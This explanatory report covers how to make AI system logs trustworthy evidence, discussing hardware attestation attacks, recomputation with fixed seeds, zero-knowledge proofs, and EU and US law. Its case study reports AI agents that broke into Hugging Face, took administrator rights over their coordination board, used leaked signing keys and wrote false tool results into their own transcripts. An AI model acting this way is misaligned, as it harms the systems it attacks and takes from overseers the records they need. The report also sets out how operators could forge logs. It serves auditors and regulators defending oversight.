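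Fixing these flaws would require new hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to memory encryption that always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. Intel's discontinued SGX for personal computers avoided this, but manufacturers chose a simpler method for servers because servers have far more memory to protect. DDRop exploits a related omission, the lack of a way for the processor to tell whether encrypted memory holds the latest data or an old copy. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026.

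### Attacks that need only software

The manufacturers exclude physical attacks, but the environments do not reliably withstand software attacks either. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes a software attack that breaks SEV-SNP without physical access to the machine. An attacker who controls the server's startup software and its hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, can read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack succeeded every time. AMD acknowledged the vulnerability, which is within the range of threats SEV-SNP is meant to resist.

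Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *BREAKFAST*, found another way to misuse the security processor on which SEV-SNP depends. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) uses software alone to extract the root secret from which a Milan-generation AMD chip derives its attestation keys. Unlike an ordinary flaw, this can't be fixed by an update, because the secret is built into the chip. A verifier who receives a report that appears to come from such a chip can't be sure that the chip signed it.

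*TDXRay* (2026) describes a software attack on Intel TDX that leaks information about what a protected virtual machine is doing. The attack mainly threatens customers' privacy rather than the truth of a log. The researchers notified Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies that publicly rely on confidential computing for private use of AI models.

Attestation is still useful despite these results. An up-to-date TEE is a substantial obstacle to an outside intruder who takes over the company's recorder, because he probably can't enter the company's data centre and may not control the startup software. It also limits most insiders, since few employees can open a server unobserved.

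### When the operator owns the hardware

De Meulemeester and colleagues list corrupt technicians, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion as ways an attacker might reach a server. A company that owns its servers needs none of these, because it already controls the building, the hypervisor and the startup software. It can also take as long as it likes over an attack.

The underlying problem, according to Chuang and colleagues, is that manufacturers design server TEEs for data centres and rely on the operator for physical security, while many applications use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the operator. An audit log meant for disputes with its operator is one of those applications. *PAL*M* (2026), a framework for attesting to properties of large generative models, assumes an adversary who controls the host machine but also excludes physical attacks such as interposers and swapped GPUs.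 This is reasonable for a tenant worried about malicious software, but it doesn't cover the machine's owner, who can tamper with the hardware.

An attestation from hardware in the company's own building therefore gives a customer in a dispute little beyond the company's word. Cheating would take skill and deliberate effort, but the equipment for it costs only a few hundred dollars, which is negligible in a lawsuit.

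The evidence is much stronger if a cloud provider owns the machine. The company then controls only its own software, and the provider, which controls the building, has no stake in what the model told this customer. To fake a log through a physical attack, the company would need the provider to cooperate or someone who works there to take a bribe. The verifier would still have to rule out a software attack.

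She would also need evidence that the machine is in the provider's building, which an attestation doesn't contain. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) makes this point about GPUs. *TEE Anchor* proposes that the organisation holding a machine endorse it. Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain operators have begun checking where their hardware is, or accepting only listed processors known to be in secure places. Such a list would suit an AI log, provided the cloud provider or an auditor maintained it and the company couldn't add to it.

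### Running the request again

Recomputation does not rely on the company's hardware. The verifier takes the request from entry 81, runs it on a trusted copy of the model, and compares the result with the logged answer. If the model clearly produces "yes" and the log contains "no", either the entry is false or it omits part of the model's input.

The comparison is harder than checking a digest because a language model's output is usually partly random. The model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the server picks one using a random number.

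Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" a probability of 0.30. The server draws a random number u between 0 and 1, then outputs "yes" if u is below 0.70 and "no" otherwise. An honest server would output "no" 30% of the time, so a verifier who knows only the probabilities can't conclude that a logged "no" is false.

She needs the same random numbers, which computers generate from a starting value called the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence. If the seed for entry 81 produces u = 0.42, the stated model would have answered "yes", so the logged "no" is false.

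The company must not be free to choose the seed. Otherwise, it could try one seed after another until the model said "no", which would take just over three attempts on average, and log that seed. Every later check would succeed. A company with attested hardware could play a similar trick by submitting the customer's request repeatedly and presenting the run that suited it. To prevent both, the customer's software can send a random value with each request:

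```
seed = H(customer's random value ‖ request number)
```

The company must then use that seed. The customer signs her request and random value so that the company cannot later replace either one.

### Why two honest runs can differ

Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee identical answers. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits:

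```
(1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 = 1.00 + 0.004 = 1.00
1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) = 1.00 + 0.008 = 1.01
```

A GPU adds many numbers, in an order that can depend on its design, its software and how many other customers' requests it is processing. The verifier's machine may therefore calculate 0.699 for "yes" where the company's calculated 0.700. This doesn't matter if u is 0.42, but it changes the answer if u is 0.6995. Once one token differs, the model continues from different text, so the rest of the two answers may have little in common.

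The effect occurs even when the server always picks the most probable token and uses no random numbers. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported sending one request to a large open model 1,000 times with this setting and getting 80 different answers. After the company rewrote the calculations so that the number of simultaneous requests no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the change increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

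A company that accepts slower inference can make recomputation nearly exact if the verifier uses the same kind of hardware and software. Otherwise, the verifier has to allow for small differences. She should give her copy of the model both the request and the logged answer, because a newly generated answer might diverge early. She then checks whether each logged token is the one the seed would have selected, or close to it. The copy can process all the positions at once, so checking an answer is faster than generating it.

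### How often the checks are wrong

Recent schemes distinguish rounding differences from real changes well in their designers' tests. TOPLOC, published by Prime Intellect in January 2025, has the server store a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. The verifier repeats the calculations and accepts small differences. In its designers' tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, request or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. If the logging company's answers averaged 320 tokens, the fingerprints would add about 223 megabytes a day to its log.

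But a fingerprint of this kind doesn't settle the dispute about entry 81. The company could write "no" itself, run the stated model on the request followed by that false answer, and store the resulting fingerprint. The fingerprint would match because the stated model did process that text. This check is better at detecting a company that secretly serves a cheaper model than one that replaces single answers.

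DiFR, a method from November 2025, comes closer to verifying the logged output because one version checks the tokens themselves against a shared seed. In tests, this version compared honest runs with runs where the server had reduced the precision of the model's weights to four bits to save money. With 300 tokens of output, it ranked the altered run as more suspicious more than 99.9% of the time. A second version, which also uses the model's internal calculations, needed only two tokens.

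The false alarm rate depends on where the verifier sets the threshold for suspicion, so it is different from such a figure. Even a rate of 0.1% would flag about 86 correctly logged entries a day if an auditor checked all of the company's 86,400 daily outputs. A flag should therefore lead to further checks rather than an accusation.

A one-word answer also gives the verifier much less evidence than 300 tokens would. The check depends on whether u was close to the boundary between "yes" and "no". If rounding could move that boundary by 0.001 in either direction, u would be too close to call 0.2% of the time. In the other 99.8% of cases, a rerun with the right seed would settle what the model answered. Without a fixed seed, the rerun would show only that "no" had a probability of 30%.

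### Trusted weights and complete inputs

Recomputation requires the verifier to have the right model. If the company hands over a copy after the dispute begins, it could first train that copy to answer "no". To prevent this, the company should put a digest of the weights in every log entry, so that the digest is anchored before anyone complains. Sharif describes a Merkle tree with one digest for each layer of the model, which makes this practical for large models. The verifier hashes the copy she receives and compares the result with the anchored value. The rerun then tests the company's claim that it used these weights to answer the customer, so she doesn't have to take that claim on trust.

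The entry also needs all the other inputs to the run, including earlier messages, the sampling settings and any hidden instructions from the company. Suppose the model answers "yes", but the company then logs the answer as "no" and adds a hidden instruction to answer "no" to the entry's recorded inputs. A rerun would produce "no" and appear to confirm the false entry. The customer's signature on her request doesn't cover instructions she never saw, so the company should anchor a digest of its standard instructions before it uses them.

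Agents have many more inputs, such as web pages and command results, which may have changed by the time of the rerun. Seyedkazemi Ardebili tested a replay mode that supplies the model's recorded responses instead of calling the model. The replays made no live model calls in any of ten scenarios, but only two of ten workloads that used tools completed, because the system didn't also supply the tools' recorded responses. This mode can help an investigator reconstruct a run, but it can't show that the model gave the recorded responses. To test that, an investigator would recompute the model's responses, using the recorded tool results as inputs.

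Most companies won't give their weights to an outsider. An auditor could run the check on a confidential virtual machine in her own building, with the company loading its weights in encrypted form. The auditor then has the physical access, so the company can't use an interposer to fake the result, but it risks someone on the auditor's side using one to steal the model.

The company also has to keep old weights, and software that can run them, for as long as customers may bring disputes. If it deletes a model when it launches a new one, nobody can check the old model's log entries this way.

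Recomputation suits disputes because the customer has already identified the entry to check. Finding a single false entry without a complaint would require rerunning nearly the whole log. Recomputation cannot detect requests that the company never recorded, because a rerun needs the original request as input.

### Proving an answer without revealing the model

With a zero-knowledge proof, the company could prove mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing anything about the secret numbers in it, in this case the model's weights. The company would publish a commitment to its weights, similar to a digest. It would then prove that the committed weights, the customer's request and the agreed seed lead to the logged answer. The verifier would check the proof on her own computer, without having to trust the company's hardware or its manufacturer.

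The difficulty is the time it takes to produce the proof. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), though the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At one answer a second, the company would need 900 machines working in parallel to prove every answer. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 19 hours for each proof. zkPyTorch, from 2025, took around 150 seconds per token for a model with eight billion parameters, or 12.5 hours for an answer of 300 tokens.

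Proving every answer is therefore impractical, but the company could prove entry 81 in a day if a dispute arose, provided it had anchored the commitment, the inputs and the rule for the seed in advance. A court could reasonably ask why a company with an accurate log declined to do so.

The proof would still have some of the problems of recomputation. These systems work with whole numbers, so they prove the result of a rounded version of the model, which may differ from the original when two tokens are almost equally likely. The proof must also cover the choice of each token, because a proof of the probabilities alone would be consistent with either "yes" or "no". It also can't show that the customer sent the request, since the company could invent a conversation, run it through the real model, and produce a valid proof of the answer.

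## How investigators, courts and regulators treat an operator's own log

Investigators and courts usually work from a log that the operator wrote, selected and handed over, and they must decide how far to believe it. They rarely have an attested recorder or a zero-knowledge proof. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, outsiders learned a great deal from such records but still had to rely on OpenAI's own account for several points.

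### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack

AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. OpenAI then let three outsiders examine the agents' behaviour: two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the six days they spent at OpenAI's offices. They could not search OpenAI's systems, so they asked for data and analysed what they received. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, each of one agent's actions and reasoning, and a copy of the message board the agents had used to coordinate, with more than 70,000 messages and files.

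The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for places where an agent had seen the real time, for example in a reply from a web server, and spread the messages between two such places evenly:

```
t_k = t_a + (t_b − t_a) × (k − a) / (b − a)
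```

A message's time can be estimated from the known times of an earlier and a later message. If an agent saw 14:00 at message 200 and 14:10 at message 260, the estimate for message 230 is 14:05. This assumes that every message took equally long. If one command between messages 200 and 230 ran for eight of the ten minutes, the true time was closer to 14:09.

To test the method, Wijk and colleagues hid known times one at a time and estimated each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was about 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered stretches where the method had many nearby times to use. OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions. The investigators' times were right to within a few seconds for the ten they had read directly from a transcript,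 and to within a few minutes for the ten they had estimated. The estimates are accurate enough to put the stages of a three-day attack in order, but not to decide which of two agents acted first when their actions were a minute apart.

To check the transcripts for missing activity, they drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They found the action for 93, and for six more they found only the agent that had probably written the message or the script behind it. They concluded that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Much of the rest was missing because a transcript stopped early or because the containers (the isolated environments in which the agents ran) were reset. With 93 matches in a sample of only 100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

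An earlier comparison of this kind had revealed a much larger gap. OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. The investigators could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack to that set, and OpenAI's own larger check found that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. OpenAI then ran a simple search for agents that used the board and supplied the resulting 1,196 transcripts, some of which duplicated the first set. The investigators learned that some agents had put false tool results into their own transcripts only while working with this fuller set.

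### What rested on OpenAI's word

OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and Wijk and colleagues noticed no evidence of redaction. But careful redaction may leave none, and they had no earlier digest to compare the files with.

The copy of the message board had a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, and said that by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights on the system that held the board. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the messages, but they had no transcripts from those last days and could not rule it out.

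OpenAI also chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The company could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators state that, apart from the cuts they mention, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers have to trust the investigators on this, but they are at least a separate party from the one that supplied the evidence.

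At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained false tool results. All the false results the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The false results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders or monitors see, unless OpenAI meant only attempts to edit finished logs.

### Which gaps better logging would have closed

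| Gap in the evidence | What would have closed it | What would not have been enough |
|---|---|---|
| Actions had no times | A recorder that writes the time in every entry, with frequent anchors to check its clock | A signature from an HSM |
| Resets erased some activity | A recorder outside the container that receives each action immediately | An anchor, which can reveal a loss but can't restore the text |
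| OpenAI selected the transcripts | An anchored list of every run, made as the runs started | A signature on each transcript that OpenAI supplied |
| Outsiders couldn't check for redactions | Anchors from the days of the attack | A digest that OpenAI computed when it handed over the files |
| Some tool results were false | A recorder beyond the agents' reach that captures the commands actually run | Anchors and an HSM, which preserve a false result as well as a true one |
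| OpenAI set the dates, and its agreement with the investigators limited the questions | No logging tool | All of the above |

Anchors would have helped most with redactions, because OpenAI had no reason during the attack to expect that it would want to edit these transcripts. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found evidence only on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. If OpenAI had anchored the transcripts each day, the investigators could have checked every file against a root from before OpenAI had a motive to change it.

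An HSM would have added less, because nobody doubted that the transcripts came from OpenAI. An HSM would have mattered if OpenAI had signed its logs with a key stored on the same systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another of OpenAI's models found signing-key material left by earlier agents and used it to create an administrator credential. A log-signing key in an ordinary file could have been exposed in the same way.

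The investigators did have access to one account from outside OpenAI. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 attack events, according to The Record. The company also reported cutting off the attackers on 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues found that the transcripts supported this date. Investigators could use Hugging Face's records to confirm what reached its servers, but not to learn what the agents had planned among themselves.

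Better logs would still have been hard to analyse. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. They found errors in its work and acknowledge that they can't rule out deliberate deception. OpenAI's staff had also missed the significance of evidence they already had. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agent activity, and OpenAI reports that the on-call staff traced it to a test run and advised that the run could continue.

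### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The investigators depended on OpenAI's invitation, but the EU's AI Act will soon legally require some operators to keep logs. The requirement covers high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants or banks use to assess credit. A general chatbot like the one that gave the 14:03 answer usually falls outside this category.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after release. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

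Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Other laws, especially those on data protection, can change the period.

A six-month retention period may be too short. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga points out that Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by one of its agents. A victim who learned of an incident that late would have about two months to request the logs before the operator could delete them.

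None of the three articles mentions hashes, signatures, external timestamps or any other cryptographic protection. Their wording would allow a company to keep its logs in a database that its own administrators can edit. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance, but it doesn't stop a provider from rewriting its own records.

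These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit. For AI in products covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

Even then, the Act won't cover every system whose logs matter. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that European reporting rules may not apply to the internal model that carried out most of the attack. The logging duties have a similar gap, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market.

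### Two standards for AI logs

Companies will look to technical standards for the detail the Act leaves out. If a company follows a harmonised European standard whose reference the EU has published, authorities presume that the company meets the requirements the standard covers.

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that ISO/IEC 24970 is intended to be the international specification for AI system logging, while the European standard prEN 18229-1 connects such work to the Act. Neither was final on 5 June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, which national standards bodies vote on without making further technical changes. prEN 18229-1 was at the enquiry stage, when those bodies can still propose technical changes.

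ISO says its standard covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. That description does not mention protecting a log against its own operator. The European standard covers logging together with transparency and human oversight. Conforming to either standard may therefore not be enough for a company that wants evidence its opponents will accept.

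### What a qualified timestamp proves in a European court

A different EU regulation, eIDAS, does give weight to cryptographic evidence. Under Article 41, courts presume that a qualified timestamp gives the correct date and time and that the data attached to it has not changed. Only a supervised service can issue one. The service must undergo an audit at least every two years, and its clock must follow Coordinated Universal Time. If the service causes damage by breaking the regulation, courts presume that it acted intentionally or negligently unless it can show otherwise.

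If the company had obtained a qualified timestamp for the 14:03 batch, it wouldn't need to prove that the time was right. A customer who disputed the time would have to produce evidence against it. A court can't reject an ordinary timestamp or a blockchain anchor merely because it is electronic or unqualified, but the party relying on it may have to show that it is reliable.

The presumption doesn't cover whether the entry is accurate. If the recorder wrote "no" when the model answered "yes", the court would presume that the false entry existed at 14:03 and had not changed since. The customer could argue that the entry was false from the start without having to rebut the presumption.

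eIDAS gives similar weight to two other tools. A qualified electronic seal, which is an organisation's counterpart to a personal signature, brings a presumption about the origin of the data as well as its integrity. Since 2024 the regulation has also recognised qualified electronic ledgers, whose records courts presume to be unaltered and in a unique and accurate chronological order. A ledger of this kind would help the company to show that it had registered one root before another, but not that it had registered every answer.

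### Certified records in US courts

In US federal courts, a party must first authenticate a record by offering enough evidence for a jury to find that the record is what the party claims. Since December 2017, the Federal Rules of Evidence have allowed a written certificate to replace a live witness for this step. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person certifies that an electronic process or system generated the record and produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers copies from a device, storage medium or file, and the qualified person usually certifies that the copy's hash matches the original's. The party must give its opponent notice and a chance to challenge the certificate.

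The committee that drafted these rules used a defamatory web page as an example. A certificate can establish that a printout of the page is authentic, but the defendant can still argue that somebody else put the statement there. Likewise, an engineer could certify that entry 81 is an exact copy from the company's log, and the customer could still argue that the entry was false when the recorder wrote it.

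The company may also have to overcome the rule against hearsay, which generally excludes statements made outside court when a party offers them as true. Rule 803(6) makes an exception for records that a business routinely makes at about the time of an event. The exception does not apply if the opponent shows that the source or the circumstances make the record untrustworthy. Evidence that an administrator could edit the log unnoticed, and had a reason to do so, would support that argument. An anchor from 14:03 would help the company answer it. If the log supports the customer, she can use it more easily, because the hearsay rule does not exclude a company's own statements when its opponent offers them against it.

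### The Post Office and its accounting system

A presumption that favours the operator can do great harm if the other side cannot rebut it. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. This presumption helped the Post Office when it prosecuted people who ran its branches, using shortfalls reported by its accounting system, Horizon. Between 1999 and 2015, UK courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon data, though other prosecutors brought some of those cases.

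In 2019 the High Court in London found that faults in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, could cause shortfalls in branch accounts. It also found that staff at Fujitsu, which supplied the system, could change those accounts remotely without the branch's knowledge. Subpostmasters prosecuted over shortfalls had needed evidence of this years earlier, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that contained it.

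A customer in a dispute over an AI log would have the same difficulty. To challenge the presumption that the recorder worked correctly, she would need its code, fault reports and access records, all of which belong to the company. A court that presumes a log is reliable should therefore also order the company to disclose them.

### Logging guidance from the US government

Recent US federal policy gives more attention to protecting logs than the EU's AI Act does. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), a memorandum from OMB, the White House budget office, sets requirements for federal agencies. CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, has published a Logging Reference Architecture to help civilian agencies meet them. Agencies have 90 days from its publication to submit their logging plans. Carahsoft's *New Federal Logging Mandate Explicitly Requires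 OT and IoT Visibility* gives the publication date as 20 August, so the plans are due by 18 November.

CISA's logging guidance treats logging as critical to security and warns that compromising the logging system can "corrupt evidence", according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*. It asks agencies to decide which records must remain immediately searchable, which can move to cheaper storage, and which need unchangeable storage suitable for evidence. Swish's *CISA’s Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* reports that the guidance also asks whether a log's integrity and origin are protected well enough for investigators to use it as evidence.

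CISA distinguishes an AI system's conclusions from records of events. When a model analyses a log, agencies should treat its output as derived data and preserve the link to the original record so that others can reproduce or challenge the result. The METR and Redwood investigation clearly needed this because much of its analysis came from a model.

The memorandum rates agencies' progress on four levels, and in Carahsoft's summary, log hashing first appears at the third. If an agency keeps the hashes itself, they do little to help an outsider in a dispute with the agency.

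Guidance specifically for AI agents followed on 16 October 2026, when NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. According to the National Law Review's summary, organisations should keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's actions, tool calls and reasoning, and should keep agents away from the logs and the monitoring systems. People should verify the key facts of an incident, with cross-checks by models from outside the family that caused it.

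These practices would have addressed several of the difficulties at OpenAI, including the missing times, the false tool results and the use of GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate its own actions. But they mainly guard against the agent. An operator could store its logs where no agent can change them but its own administrators can. The practices also include using independent external auditors and sharing transcripts with affected parties. This gives outsiders a chance to find inconsistencies, but the operator still supplies the transcripts.

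MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to examine how logging should change for AI incidents. As a result, NIST could update its general guide to log management with advice on the origin of records and on forensic evidence.

### Penalties and audits

Institutions can address some problems that cryptography can't. A digest can't reveal that an entry was false when it was recorded, but an engineer who knows can testify, and a manager who ordered the false entry can go to prison. Under US law, anyone who knowingly makes a false entry in a record to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison. Under the AI Act, a company that gives authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

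Courts can also penalise the loss of evidence. In a US civil case, the judge may tell the jury to presume that lost electronic information was unfavourable to the party that lost it. That party must have failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the information for the lawsuit, and must have intended to deprive its opponent of it. The rule applies only if the information once existed and cannot be replaced. It would cover the text of entry 81 if the company had deleted it, but not an answer the company never recorded.

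A penalty deters a dishonest company only if the company thinks it might be caught. If handing a false log to a regulator saved the company €1 million and the fine were €7.5 million, the expected fine would exceed the saving only if the chance of discovery were above about 13%. When the company holds the only record, that chance may be close to zero. Customers' signed receipts, early anchors and records held by other companies strengthen the deterrent by making discovery more likely.

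Audits have a similar limit, because an auditor sees mainly what the operator provides. The METR and Redwood investigators first received transcripts covering about 30% of the relevant activity, even though OpenAI was cooperating. They discovered the gap because they also had the message board. An operator with something to hide could have withheld the board too, or supplied a version that matched the transcripts it had selected.

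Voluntary access can also influence what auditors write. Wijk and colleagues say they knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. Their openness makes the report more credible, but a company can still decline to invite them again.

A regulator or court can demand records and punish a refusal, but it has to know what to ask for, and it can't obtain a record that the operator never made. It should therefore begin with the parties on the other side of the system's actions, such as the customer who received an answer, the bank that took a payment or the company whose servers an agent entered. If their records contain an event that is missing from the operator's log, the regulator or court can ask the operator about that event, and a false reply would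 carry a penalty.
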